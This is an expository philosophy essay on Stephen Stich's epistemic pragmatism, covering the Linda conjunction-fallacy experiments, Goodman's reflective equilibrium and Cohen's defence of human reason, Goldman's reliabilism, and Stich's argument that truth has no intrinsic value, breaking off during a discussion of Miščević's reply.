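# Judging Ways of Reasoning by What They Achieve: Epistemic Pragmatism and the Value of Truth

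## The question of what makes one way of reasoning better than another

Epistemic pragmatism is the view that one way of forming and revising beliefs is better than another if it is more likely to bring about the things its user values for their own sake. Most work in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, starts instead from the idea that good reasoning leads to either true beliefs or justified ones. Stephen Stich (1990) rejected both versions of that idea in *The Fragmentation of Reason*. He treated reasoning as a tool that people should judge by what it does for them, and he accepted that the best way to reason may therefore differ from one person to the next.

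José Luis Bermúdez, reviewing Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, names the book as one of Stich's two most prominent. The other, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), argued that psychological theories should make philosophers rethink their accounts of the mind. Between the two, Stich published the paper *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), which placed experimental psychologists in a line of thinkers, including Bacon, Hume and Freud, who disagreed with Aristotle that man is a rational animal. Winther (2013), reviewing *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, credits the social psychologist Richard Nisbett with a very large influence on this side of Stich's thought. Stich says that from 2000 onward he and his students helped create experimental philosophy, which uses the methods of psychology to check philosophers' claims.

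### The Linda problem

The best-known experiment behind the book concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report giving this description to 142 undergraduates and asking which of two statements was more probable: "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." Eighty-five percent chose the second.

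That answer breaks the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone. Suppose that 1,000 women fit the description and 50 of them work as bank tellers. However many feminists there are among the 1,000, the feminist bank tellers all come out of those 50. If 40 of the 50 are feminists, the probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller." In symbols, P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T), and the last factor cannot exceed 1. (The simpler product P(T) × P(F) is correct only when the two facts are independent, but the rule holds either way.)

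Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to a rule of thumb they called representativeness, by which people judge how probable a thing is by how well it matches a picture they already have. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description match her better, even though it then applies to fewer people. One group ranked eight statements about her by probability and another ranked them by resemblance, and the two average rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

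The students may, however, have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "a bank teller and not a feminist," in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule out this reading. The most direct was to add "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first statement. The error rate fell to 57 percent, which suggests that the wording matters but that misreading cannot explain all the errors. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, later found far fewer errors when they repeated the two-statement version with students in California, some of whom could earn $4 for the correct answer or discuss the problem first.

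| Version of the problem | People | Share who erred | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements, no reward | 142 | 85% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| "Whether or not" wording, rating scale | 75 | 57% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Choosing which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Graduate students with several statistics courses, rating scale | 64 | 36% | Tversky and Kahneman |
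| Two statements, alone, no reward for accuracy | 86 | 58% | Charness and colleagues |
| The same, with $4 for the correct answer | 94 | 33% | Charness and colleagues |
| In groups of three, no reward for accuracy | 39 | 26% | Charness and colleagues |
| In groups of three, with $4 for the correct answer | 48 | 10% | Charness and colleagues |

Charness and colleagues concluded that economists need not worry much about the fallacy. That may be right for decisions people discuss with money at stake, but it is less reassuring for snap judgments or for experts working alone. In a medical version of the problem, Tversky and Kahneman found that practicing physicians broke the rule 91 percent of the time on average. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, a reply to his critics, Stich (1991) granted that it is hard to show that people in any single experiment are reasoning fallaciously, since they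 may misunderstand the task or bring in premises of their own. His question requires only that people sometimes reason badly enough to make improvement worthwhile.

### Changing reasoning and improving it

Stich (1991), in a précis of two chapters of his book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, separates two questions about what could be done about these results. The empirical question is which interventions would change how people reason. The table gives part of the answer for Linda, since money, company and training in statistics all seem to help. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) complicates this answer. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people like Linda but did not reduce the same kind of error about draws of poker chips.

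The normative question is which changes would be improvements. More experiments of this kind cannot settle it, because counting errors already assumes a standard. Tversky and Kahneman used the laws of probability as their standard, much as a student of perception compares how big things look with how big they are. That choice is sensible, but we still need a reason to want our reasoning to conform to those laws. The same question arises for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from what they choose or say, when it classes a choice as a mistake instead of as evidence of a preference. If someone bets on the feminist bank teller, the system can discount that bet only by assuming a standard of good reasoning that the person failed to meet, and it cannot get that standard from the bet itself.

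Philosophers have offered three main answers to the normative question, and it helps to apply each to the habit of judging by resemblance.

On the first answer, the better strategy is the one that is justified by the standards built into our ordinary use of words like "justified" and "rational." One influential version looks for reflective equilibrium, the state in which people have adjusted their rules of inference and their judgments about particular inferences until the two agree. The Linda students are a hard case for this version. Most did not try to defend their answers afterwards, so they seemed to accept that they were wrong. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument from the conjunction rule and an argument from resemblance, 65 percent found the one from resemblance more convincing.

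The second answer is that the better strategy yields more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Philosophers call this approach reliabilism. A reliabilist rejects the judgment about Linda but need not reject the habit behind it, since typical cases are usually also common ones, as Tversky and Kahneman point out. For example, a person in a police uniform is generally a police officer. A reliabilist therefore has to look at how the habit performs across all the situations in which people use it, and a puzzle designed to make the habit fail is a poor sample of those situations.

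Stich himself gives the third answer, that the better strategy is the one that best serves the goals of the person using it. Some of the students could choose a statement to bet on for $10. A bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" pays, and it also pays if Linda is a teller but not a feminist, so a student who wants the $10 does worse by following resemblance. The students who only ticked a box on a questionnaire made the same error and lost nothing by it. A pragmatist therefore cannot judge the habit without knowing what the person wants and what depends on the belief, and then compares two habits by weighing their likely results.

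### Why difference does not make all ways of reasoning equal

If the best way to reason depends on the reasoner's goals, there may be no single best way. Stich reached this idea partly by considering that people may already reason in very different ways. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (Stich, 1988), he suggested that some human reasoning may resemble language, which children learn from the people around them, more than digestion, which works much the same in everyone. He admitted that the evidence was fragmentary and hard to interpret.

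Descriptive cognitive pluralism is the claim that people differ significantly in how they reason. In an encyclopedia entry, *Cognitive pluralism*, Stich reserves the term for cases where substantially different principles govern how people revise their beliefs. Differences in speed, or in which method people try first, are not enough. Normative cognitive pluralism is the claim that no single way of reasoning is the right one for everybody. One form of it is relativism, which holds that different ways are best for different people, but a pluralist could also hold that several quite different ways are equally good for everyone.

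By the strict test, the Linda experiment gives little support to the descriptive claim. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, reports that Stich's book relied on studies of this kind as evidence of diversity, and cites the philosopher Nenad Miščević's objection that nearly all the subjects make the same mistake. If 85 percent of a group give the same wrong answer for what looks like the same reason, it is natural to conclude that they share a way of reasoning. Stronger support came after the book, when Nisbett and his collaborators compared Westerners with East Asians. They described the Westerners as more inclined to detach an object from its surroundings and reason about it by categories and rules, and the East Asians as more attentive to context and more tolerant of contradiction. Although these studies also have critics, they compare people who seem to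 reason differently.

Even if the descriptive claim is true, the normative one does not follow. People also differ in how they treat infections, and some of them are wrong. Stich notes that many social scientists who believed they had found exotic forms of reasoning went on to call them primitive or "pre-logical." His reading list cites Lucien Lévy-Bruhl's *Primitive Mentality* as the classic case of an author who held that peoples reason differently and that only one way is right. Hardly anyone thinks Korean is a mistaken version of English, because we already have a view about what a language is for and believe that both languages serve that purpose. We would need a separate argument to conclude that different ways of reasoning are equally good.

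The entailment also fails in the other direction. Everyone might reason in the same way even though several other ways would be just as good, or different people would do better with different ones. If epistemic pragmatism is right, for example, two people who reason identically but have very different ambitions might each do best to change their reasoning in different ways.

### The Genie's offer

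Stich's case depends on the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. Something has intrinsic value for a person who values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps bring about something else the person values. Happiness is a common candidate for intrinsic value, and money is the usual example of instrumental value. A thing can have both kinds, as health does for many people, and people who agree that they want something can disagree about which kind of value it has.

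People may well disagree about whether true belief is valuable in itself or only as a means to other things. The same person might want true beliefs about train times only to catch trains, but want to know how old the universe is for no further reason. In his 1988 paper, Stich listed truth among the things many people care about in their mental lives, along with happiness and the power to predict and control nature, and warned that there is no guarantee we can maximize them all at once. In a footnote, however, he said he thought it a mistake to count truth as intrinsically valuable and promised to argue the point elsewhere, which he did in *The Fragmentation of Reason*.

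To find out what we value in reasoning, Stich asks us to imagine a powerful Genie who offers to make one of several changes to how our minds form and update beliefs. The Genie describes each change by its consequences, and we are to decide which offers we would take, ignoring practical obstacles. One change would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones than our present habits would. Another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Someone who values reliable reasoning ought to find the second one tempting.

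Stich predicts that most of us, once we see the matter clearly, will not be especially tempted by either offer. He reasons that we would accept an offer only if what it promises has intrinsic or instrumental value for us, and he argues that justified belief and true belief have neither for most people. His argument about truth depends on the interpretation function, which maps each belief, understood as a brain state, to the condition under which it is true. Because his prediction is about what people would choose after hearing his arguments, a survey of people who had never heard them would not refute it. But the Genie example alone gives a reader who wants the true beliefs no reason to stop wanting them.

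Critics suggested that Stich's argument, if it worked, would equally show that nobody should care whether their desires come true. In reply, Stich stressed that his Genie changes only minds. Suppose a man believes that the bridge on his way home is sound, but it has a crack. An ordinary genie could make his belief true by repairing the bridge, and he would have every reason to be grateful. Stich's Genie would leave the crack and change the man so that he is more likely to notice such things. To do the same for desires, the Genie would change what we want so that the world as it is satisfies more of our desires. Stich compares this to Stoicism and thinks few people would find it tempting.

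The Genie can also offer us a choice between two changes, with the world held fixed. Suppose both would leave us equally happy, healthy and successful by every measure we care about, except that one would give us more true beliefs. Anyone who prefers that one, and would still prefer it after thinking it over, values truth intrinsically, that is, for its own sake. To test truth's instrumental value, we can let the results differ and ask whether the change that brings more truth also brings more of the other things we want. In either case, the offer should specify the kind of true beliefs, because "more true beliefs" might mean a better grasp of medicine or a longer list of license plates, and a person could turn down the license plates without being indifferent to truth.

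## Why agreement with our own standards does not show that reasoning is good

One of the Genie's offers was a mind that forms more justified beliefs. Whether that offer is worth taking depends on what makes a belief justified. Nelson Goodman's answer, one of the most influential in twentieth-century philosophy, was that rules of reasoning are justified when they agree with the inferences we accept on reflection. If he was right, it is hard to see how an experiment could show that people reason badly when they follow rules they have thought about and still endorse.

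### Goodman's circle

Goodman was answering David Hume's puzzle about induction, which is reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not. Bread has nourished us so far, but we can suppose without contradiction that it will poison us tomorrow, so why expect it to nourish us? Stich and Nisbett (1980) explain in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* that Goodman first asked what a justification of induction should provide. It cannot provide a guarantee, because good inductive arguments sometimes have false conclusions. He turned to deduction, where we justify an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept," he wrote, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He thought induction worked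 the same way.

Suppose a woman accepts the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening. She then notices that it would let a healthy man of 40 infer that he will never die, since he has woken up every morning. She rejects that conclusion, so she narrows the rule. Later she catches herself expecting rain because she dreamed of it. She finds no rule she would endorse that supports the expectation, so she drops it. When her rules and her inferences no longer give her any reason to change either, she is in reflective equilibrium. John Rawls, who applied a modified version of the method to moral principles, coined the name. Goodman admitted that the method looks circular but thought the circle was virtuous, and he held that agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs. He could reply to Hume that our belief about bread follows from rules that fit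 our considered practice.

The claim could mean that reflective equilibrium is evidence that a rule is justified, as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, or that it is what being justified consists in. Stich thinks Goodman meant the second, and he criticizes that version. It is the stronger claim because it implies that no rule can pass the test and still be unjustified.

### Cohen's case against the experiments

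The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used Goodman's idea to defend human reason against the psychologists in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, volume 4, issue 3, 1981), which appeared with commentaries from Kahneman, Tversky, Nisbett and Stich, among others. According to *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), the core of the argument is that the norms of reasoning cannot diverge from people's actual ability to reason, because the same process, which starts from our intuitions about good reasoning, determines both.

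Cohen treated reasoning much as linguists treat grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of English from the judgments of its speakers. Those speakers make slips when they are tired or distracted, but it would be odd to say that native speakers as a whole have the wrong grammar for their own language. Linguists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. On Cohen's view, we find the correct rules of reasoning by bringing people's judgments about inferences into equilibrium, and we find their competence from the same judgments, so the two have to match. The students' answers about Linda could then be errors of performance, or not errors at all if the students misunderstood the question.

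Stich accepts the distinction between competence and performance, and says that Cohen's alternative explanations helped keep psychologists careful. But Cohen also needs reflective equilibrium to settle which rules are correct, and the comparison with grammar doesn't support this. A whole town can hardly be wrong about the grammar of its own language, but everyone there can be wrong about the odds in a dice game, and a visitor who knows the odds can then win their money.

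### A gambler who has thought it over

Stich and Nisbett attacked Goodman's account by looking for bad rules that pass his test. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome in a fair game becomes more likely the longer it fails to occur. In craps, a player throws two dice. Six of the 36 equally likely combinations add up to seven, so the chance of a seven is 1/6 on every throw. The chance of at least one seven in ten throws is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 percent. But after nine throws without a seven, a player's chance of a seven on the tenth is still 1/6. If he thinks a seven is now almost certain, he is treating the high chance of a seven in ten throws as if it were the chance on the one throw he has left.

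Many gamblers reason this way, and Stich and Nisbett saw no reason to think they would reject the principle if someone stated it to them. The logician Henry Coppée endorsed it in an 1874 textbook, writing that if a face of the dice has failed to appear in very many throws, the chances of its coming up grow "until they approach very near to certainty." He was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when the book first appeared. Coppée's rule and his inferences agreed with each other, so both were justified on Goodman's account, though hardly anyone would say that they were.

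Another of their examples comes from experiments on how people judge whether a treatment works. In one set of figures, 581 of 664 treated patients recover, as do 287 of 328 untreated patients. The recovery rate is 87.5 percent in both groups, so the figures give no evidence that the treatment does anything. Many people still conclude from the 581 recoveries that it helps. When asked, they are prepared to defend the rule they seem to be using, that if one event often follows another, the earlier one makes the later one more likely.

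Reflection does not always correct an error, even when people see the evidence against it. Stich describes experiments by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in which people saw four half-covered cards. The visible halves showed a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. People had to say which cards they needed to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only the first and last cards could break the rule, but just five of 128 university students chose those two. Some of those who had chosen only the first card then uncovered the last one and found a circle on its left. They agreed that this card made the rule false, but many still insisted that they had needed to see only the first.

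None of this proves that bad rules survive careful reflection in many people. Stich and Nisbett acknowledged that some of their cases rest on anecdote and that the experiments offer little evidence about which rules people would explicitly accept. But the objection to Goodman does not depend on how many people accept bad rules. In his 1988 paper, Stich observed that if the gambler's fallacy *could* be in equilibrium for someone, then being in equilibrium is different from being justified, at least in the ordinary sense of "justified." Cohen's difficulty is greater than this suggests, because his argument was supposed to rule out such cases before anyone ran an experiment.

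### Teachers, experts and rebels

A defender of Goodman can reply that people like Coppée had not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett found that they could often talk someone out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws could affect the dice. Perhaps a rule is in stable equilibrium only if it would survive this sort of instruction.

But instruction can also lead people toward the fallacy. Stich and Nisbett got a few people who rejected it to wonder whether they were right, by arguing that a fair coin gives about half heads in the long run, so a run of heads must be followed by extra tails to make up for it. The mistake in this argument takes some thought to see. If a coin comes up heads ten times and is then tossed 990 more times, we should expect 495 heads from those tosses and 505 in all, or 50.5 percent. After 10,000 tosses in all, the expected share is 50.05 percent. The share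 approaches half without any extra tails because the first ten tosses become a smaller part of the total. Stich and Nisbett stopped before they had converted anyone, for what they called "obvious moral reasons," so we do not know how often they would have succeeded. Still, a confident professor could probably lead many students to either view.

Cohen also appealed to teaching. In his comments on *The Fragmentation of Reason*, he wrote that everyone with an intellectual conscience believes that he or she can in principle "teach anyone else what the correct inferential rules are." Stich replied that some people with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia plainly can't be taught these rules, unless "in principle" is so loose that the claim becomes trivial. The objection is fair, but Cohen could limit his claim to healthy adults without losing much. A better reply is that teaching a rule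 cannot make it correct. If the professor with the coin and the professor with the dice both succeed, we need some other reason to say that only one of them taught the truth.

Cohen hinted at what the other reason might be when he wrote that people can value different possible worlds, but there is only one actual world to be known, and so only one subject matter for inquiry. Stich suspected that Cohen had a point, and admitted that he did not know what his own relativism implied about the world. But if we prefer one set of rules because it gets the world right, we are appealing to truth and no longer to what people accept on reflection.

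Others have tried to save the test by requiring *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules of inference must also fit their other beliefs, including their philosophical views. It is hard to show whether anyone's rules pass this test. Stich adds that more bad rules may pass it than pass the narrow version, since many people have outlandish philosophical views.

Stich and Nisbett preferred to change whose judgment counts. A gambler whose rule fits his own equilibrium can still appeal to that of experts on probability, who reject the rule. But "justified" cannot simply mean "accepted by the recognized experts," because someone can say that the experts are wrong about a rule without contradicting himself. Stich and Nisbett therefore proposed that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accepted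 that some disputes about justification would then have no rational resolution, and would depend on things like social power and personal style. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised another problem, which Stich later conceded. A group might choose a charismatic crank as its expert, and we would not want to say that his followers are rational to reason as he does.

### Rival notions of justification

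Stich tried for some years to find a better definition of "justified" before he decided that even a perfect one would not tell us how to reason. He used the term "analytic epistemology" for any attempt to settle which rules of reasoning are right by analyzing the concepts we already have.

His main example is Alvin Goldman, who is both a leading reliabilist and, on Stich's reading, an analytic epistemologist. Goldman asks which rules permit or forbid a person to hold a belief, and then what makes a set of such rules the right one. Some philosophers answer that the rules must lead to a coherent set of beliefs, others that they must lead to true ones. To choose between these answers, Goldman compares what each implies about particular cases with our intuitions about those cases.

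Stich reports that Goldman ends up defining a justified belief as one that comes from a psychological process that would yield a high enough ratio of true beliefs to false ones in "normal worlds." These are possible worlds in which our general beliefs about what exists and what the world is like are true. Goldman chose normal worlds over the actual world because he thought the resulting definition fit our intuitions better.

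Several parts of this definition could have been different. Suppose that our general picture of the world is wrong in some respect, so that the actual world is not a normal one. To use invented figures, Method A would give 95 percent true beliefs in normal worlds but gives only 80 percent in the actual world, while Method B would give 85 percent in normal worlds and gives 92 percent in the actual one. Which method counts as more reliable then depends on whether the definition measures reliability in normal worlds or in the actual world.

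| Standard for "justified" | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% true in normal worlds | Justified | Not justified |
| At least 90% true in the actual world | Not justified | Justified |
| At least 75% true in the actual world | Justified | Justified |
| At least 97% true in normal worlds | Not justified | Not justified |

We could also define normal worlds by the general beliefs of some other culture, or count only beliefs on subjects that matter to the person. Each change gives a new notion that resembles justification, and Stich calls a belief JUSTIFIED* if it meets one of these other standards. English speakers use only one of these many notions, the one in the first row if Goldman is right. Stich thinks we use it because of accidents of culture and history. If our history had gone differently, we might have grown up praising beliefs for being JUSTIFIED*, and our intuitions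 would presumably have supported that standard instead.

He concludes that we have no special reason to value being justified. He predicts that most people will stop thinking justified beliefs are worth having for their own sake once they see how arbitrary the notion of justification is. Justified beliefs might still be useful as a means to other things, but so might JUSTIFIED* ones, and he knows of no good argument that the inherited notion is the most useful. He would not know how to choose between a mind with more justified beliefs and one with more JUSTIFIED* beliefs.

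The philosopher Wesley Salmon made a similar point in 1957. Peter Strawson had argued that it is easy to show that induction is reasonable, because when we call a belief about the world "reasonable," part of what we mean is that induction supports it. Salmon answered that if this is what the word means, it is not clear why anyone should want to be reasonable. He thought most of us want methods suited to our ends.

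I may have learned arithmetic only because of where I was born, but that doesn't make arithmetic any worse. If we have a standard only by accident, the fact that it is ours is no reason to keep it, though there may be other reasons. A reliabilist has an obvious one, that justified beliefs tend to be true. Stich accepts that if Goldman's analysis is correct, someone who values truth has a reason to care about justification. But that reason comes from valuing truth, and this person would be just as interested in reliable methods if "justified" meant something else.

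Stich's prediction about what people will value is also doubtful. People often go on loving the songs they grew up with after realizing that they would have loved different ones had they grown up elsewhere, and someone could feel the same way about justified belief. Stich admits that he has no argument that would move such a person, whom he needlessly insults as an "epistemic xenophobe." The attachment may be sincere, but it gives nobody else grounds to reason that way, and it does little to help someone who wants to know whether the standards they grew up with are any good.

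A follower of Wittgenstein might object that this last question makes no sense, because justifications have to stop somewhere and they stop at our shared standards. Stich agrees that they stop somewhere, but he thinks we can go at least one step further and ask whether reasoning by our standards makes people happier or better at predicting what will happen. People care about these things whatever the word "justified" means.

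### Adding other people's standards to our own

Goldman thought that this case against analyzing our concepts relied on the possibility of other cultures with different concepts. If there are such cultures, he suggested, "we might simply add the others to our repertoire." Stich replied that he had mentioned other cultures only to make the problem vivid. The alternatives to our notion of justification, such as those in the table, exist whether or not anybody uses them.

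He also thought the suggestion to add standards confused learning to apply a standard with coming to value it. Suppose that some culture rates beliefs by how well they agree with a sacred text. An outsider could learn to give these ratings very well and still not care how his own beliefs scored. If Goldman meant only that we could learn to apply other standards, Stich had no objection, but this does not help us choose how to reason. If Goldman meant that we should come to value whatever any culture values in a belief, Stich found the idea bizarre.

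Ernest Sosa made a more careful version of the proposal in *A defense of the use of intuitions in philosophy* (2009). Stich, Jonathan Weinberg and Shaun Nichols had argued that if different groups use "knowledge" for different things, philosophers need a reason to favor what their own group picks out. Sosa did not see why anyone had to choose. Someone can value owning both river banks and money banks, although we call both "banks," and one person can rate cars by speed and another by economy without disagreeing. Similarly, we could value several different "commodities" called knowledge.

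Stich, in *Replies to Critics*, answered that a person who values both kinds of bank but can afford only one still has to decide which she values more. Rules about what we may believe raise a worse problem, because one rule can permit a belief that another forbids. His 1988 paper cites a study that may provide an example, by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, of the Yoruba, a people of West Africa. They argue that the Yoruba word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "know," covers only what a person has witnessed, so that most of what we call scientific knowledge would not count. Suppose one rule permits us to be certain of anything we know in the English sense, and another forbids certainty about anything that is not *mo*. Most of us have inferred or been told that the earth goes around the sun, so the first rule permits us to be certain of it and the second forbids it, even if we value both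 kinds of knowledge.

Sosa could say that one standard permits the belief and the other forbids it, which is no more contradictory than a car's being fast and uneconomical. But that leaves us not knowing what to believe. Sosa wants to explain what knowledge is and how far it extends, and he can do that while describing several things that people call knowledge. Stich wants to know which methods of inquiry to use. He compares Sosa's approach to that of a moral philosopher who carefully describes what each group means by "permissible," including a group that thinks it permissible to kill and enslave outsiders, but never says which of these things we may do.

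### Whether intuitions vary and where they come from

Goldman and Sosa both rely on intuitions. An intuition here is a spontaneous judgment, a sense of the word that Stich and Tobia trace to linguistics in *Intuition and Its Critics*. When someone asks whether a sentence is grammatical, for example, an answer comes to mind almost immediately. Philosophers have similar reactions to stories about knowledge and justification. Stich and Nisbett themselves relied on an intuition when they said that the gambler's inference is clearly unjustified.

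Goodman's critics were entitled to rely on intuitions, even by the standards Stich set later. In his 2009 replies, Stich says that intuitions are perfectly good evidence about the people who have them, including what those people mean by "justified", which Goodman's critics were trying to establish. Stich objects when philosophers use intuitions to find out what knowledge itself is, or which methods of inquiry are good. He now says his best argument against doing so rests on the empirical premise that intuitions differ between people and between groups. If they do, it is hard to see why we should trust our own intuitions over other people's.

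The mere possibility that cultures differ in their intuitions is not enough to discredit relying on them. Stich accepts his critics' point that people from different cultures could also, in principle, perceive the same scene differently, and nobody gives up on eyesight for that reason. He and Sosa agree that the experiments so far, which Stich describes as few and rather unsophisticated, have not established actual differences beyond reasonable doubt. They also agree that real disagreement would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on intuitions, because that person would have to explain why so many others are wrong. Sosa thinks the groups may just mean different things by "knowledge," in which case they do not disagree. Stich replies that this depends on when two people count as having the same concept, and that Sosa has not given his view on that.

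This position is more cautious than the one Stich took against Goldman in 1991, when it did not matter whether anybody actually used the alternative standards. He grants that there is some tension between his earlier and later views. The two arguments have different targets, since the earlier one is about whether we should care if our beliefs are justified and the later one is about whether intuitions are good evidence, so one could fail without the other. Everyone in the experiments agreed that a belief based only on a "special feeling" is not knowledge. If all people turned out to share a core of intuitions, the argument from variation would no longer apply to those intuitions, and it would be harder to attribute them to the accidents of one culture's history.

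Even if everyone shared the same intuitions, Stich would want to know why, because some explanations would give us confidence in those intuitions and others would undermine them. He does not think intuitions are irrelevant in principle. He also rejects the philosopher Robert Cummins's argument that we should not trust intuitions until we have checked them against something independent, as we check a new instrument, because large parts of mathematics would fail that test.

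The gambler's fallacy may have an explanation of this kind. In a footnote to their 1980 paper, Stich and Nisbett pass on a reviewer's example of a person waiting for an elevator. If the elevator is equally likely to come at any moment in the next five minutes, and is sure to come by then, the chance that it will come in the next minute is 1/5 at the start, 1/2 after three minutes, and 1 after four. The person is right to think that the elevator is overdue. Stich and Nisbett wondered whether people commit the gambler's fallacy because they apply to dice a habit that works well in such cases. If so, we would have good reason to ignore the intuition that a seven is due when we bet on dice, even if people in every culture shared it.

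## The argument that truth has no value for its own sake

A reliabilist objects to the gambler's feeling that a seven is due because the feeling gives him false beliefs about the dice. Stich asked what is bad about false beliefs. The obvious answer is that they will cost the gambler money, but that answer makes truth valuable only as a means to other things. Many people think truth is worth having even when nothing else depends on it. Stich argued that most of them would change their minds if they understood what makes a belief true.

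As with justification, he argues that we value truth only because we inherited it. This is harder to accept for truth, because another culture might well have different standards for what counts as a good reason, but whether Thales ever drank water seems to depend on Thales and not on anyone's culture.

### From brain states to true*

We can set out the argument that Stich gives in six steps.

1. Each belief is a state of somebody's brain.
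2. A brain state is true or false only under an interpretation function, which pairs it with a condition in the world. The belief is true if that condition holds.
3. Many other functions pair the same brain states with different conditions, and each of them gives us another property that resembles truth. A belief that comes out true under one of these other functions is true*.
4. We use our own function because it fits our intuitions, and we have those intuitions because of our history. Nobody compared the alternatives and found ours to be the best.
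5. Nothing special, therefore, sets true beliefs above true* ones.
6. Most people who see this will not value true beliefs for their own sake.

Stich's example is the belief expressed by "Thales drank water." Our function links one part of this belief to Thales and another to H2O, so the belief is true if Thales drank H2O. These links follow chains of causes. People who knew Thales used his name, others picked it up from them, and eventually it reached us. A rival function keeps the link to Thales but links the other part to anything that is either H2O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Under this function, the belief is true* if Thales drank either one.

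| What Thales drank | "Thales drank water" | "Thales never drank water" |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | True and true* | Neither |
| XYZ but no H2O | True* only | True only |
| Neither liquid | Neither | True and true* |

The last column shows that the claim that Thales drank water is true* in more cases than it is true, while its denial is true* in fewer, so being true* is not just an easier test than being true. But XYZ is imaginary, so nobody has ever drunk any, and the two properties coincide for everything Thales actually drank. The example shows that the conditions for the two properties differ, but not that any of our beliefs has one property and lacks the other.

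Other rivals do change the scores. In *Caring About the Truth*, Miščević (1991) discusses an example from Stich's book, in which the biblical Jonah spends time inside a great fish and preaches in Nineveh. Suppose the name goes back to a real man called Jonah who did none of this, and another man, whom Miščević calls Samues, did all of it. Our function links the name to the man called Jonah, while a rival function links it to whoever did the deeds, which is Samues.

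Suppose a reader of the Bible has ten beliefs that she would express with the name "Jonah." Four are about his family and home town. They fit the man called Jonah but not Samues, so they are true but not true*. The other six are about the fish and Nineveh. They fit only Samues, so they are true* but not true. If the Genie got her to give up those six, all her remaining beliefs would be true and none would be true*. Stich expects conflicts like this to be common, so anyone who wants more true beliefs must often be willing to give up true* ones. He thinks that people who make this choice without examining it are letting tradition decide what they value.

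### Different meanings or different kinds of truth

Some philosophers would object to the first step. They would say that the belief that Thales drank water is by its nature about Thales and water, so no state with a different truth condition could be the same belief. This objection does little to weaken the argument, because Stich could drop the word "belief" and ask why we should want brain states that are true under our function.

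It is also hard to deny that the rival functions exist, since a function here is only a way of pairing things up. Miščević borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. The sounds of "Empedocles leaped" could also be a German sentence about Empedocles being in love, because "leaped" sounds like *liebt*. An English speaker and a German speaker would check different facts to find out whether the sentence was true because they give the same sounds different meanings, not because they use different kinds of truth.

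The same seems to hold for true*. When we call the belief about Thales true*, we mean that it would be true if it meant that he drank H2O or XYZ. Perrine (2021) makes the objection briefly in a note in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, saying that Stich fails to distinguish carefully between truth and reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. He credits Alvin Goldman and William Alston with the same point. If they are right, Stich has shown that our way of giving meanings to brain states is one of many, but it doesn't follow that truth is too.

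Stich thinks there is nothing special about our function because it is, in his words, a "hodge-podge." We connect names to people in one way and words like "water" to substances in another, and he thinks these methods have nothing in common except that we find them acceptable. He may be right that the methods are untidy, but a post office also uses a mixture of vans, boats and bicycles, and that does not make it arbitrary who should get a letter. To show that our function is arbitrary, Stich needs to show that its methods serve no common purpose, and a list of differences between them cannot show that.

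Miščević tests the argument by asking whom we would recognize as a truth seeker. One biblical scholar wants to know about the man who was called Jonah, and another wants to know about the man who was inside the fish, whatever his name was. We would say that the second scholar is looking for the truth about a different man. If Stich were right that we care specifically about truth under our own function, we should instead think that he has some other, strange goal. Miščević thinks we would also recognize Martian scientists as truth seekers, even if their way of referring to things was too complicated for us to follow. He adds that a biologist who speaks only English cares whether his English sentences are true, and nobody thinks this makes him less devoted to truth than a colleague who also speaks Croatian.

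The comparison with health helps explain why Stich's description of truth leaves people indifferent. A doctor could describe in technical terms what every organ in a healthy body does. If someone read a jogger one line of this description and asked whether she cared about that, she might well say no, but she would still care about her health. Similarly, describing truth as a relation between brain states and the far ends of various causal chains may itself make people indifferent to it. Stich predicts what people will value once they see the matter clearly, but a technical account of something may hide the reason they valued it.

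### Caring about Mary

Miščević thinks that caring whether a belief is true is just caring about what the belief is about. If I care whether my belief that Mary loves me is true, that is because I care whether Mary loves me, not because I have any particular interest in the state of my brain.

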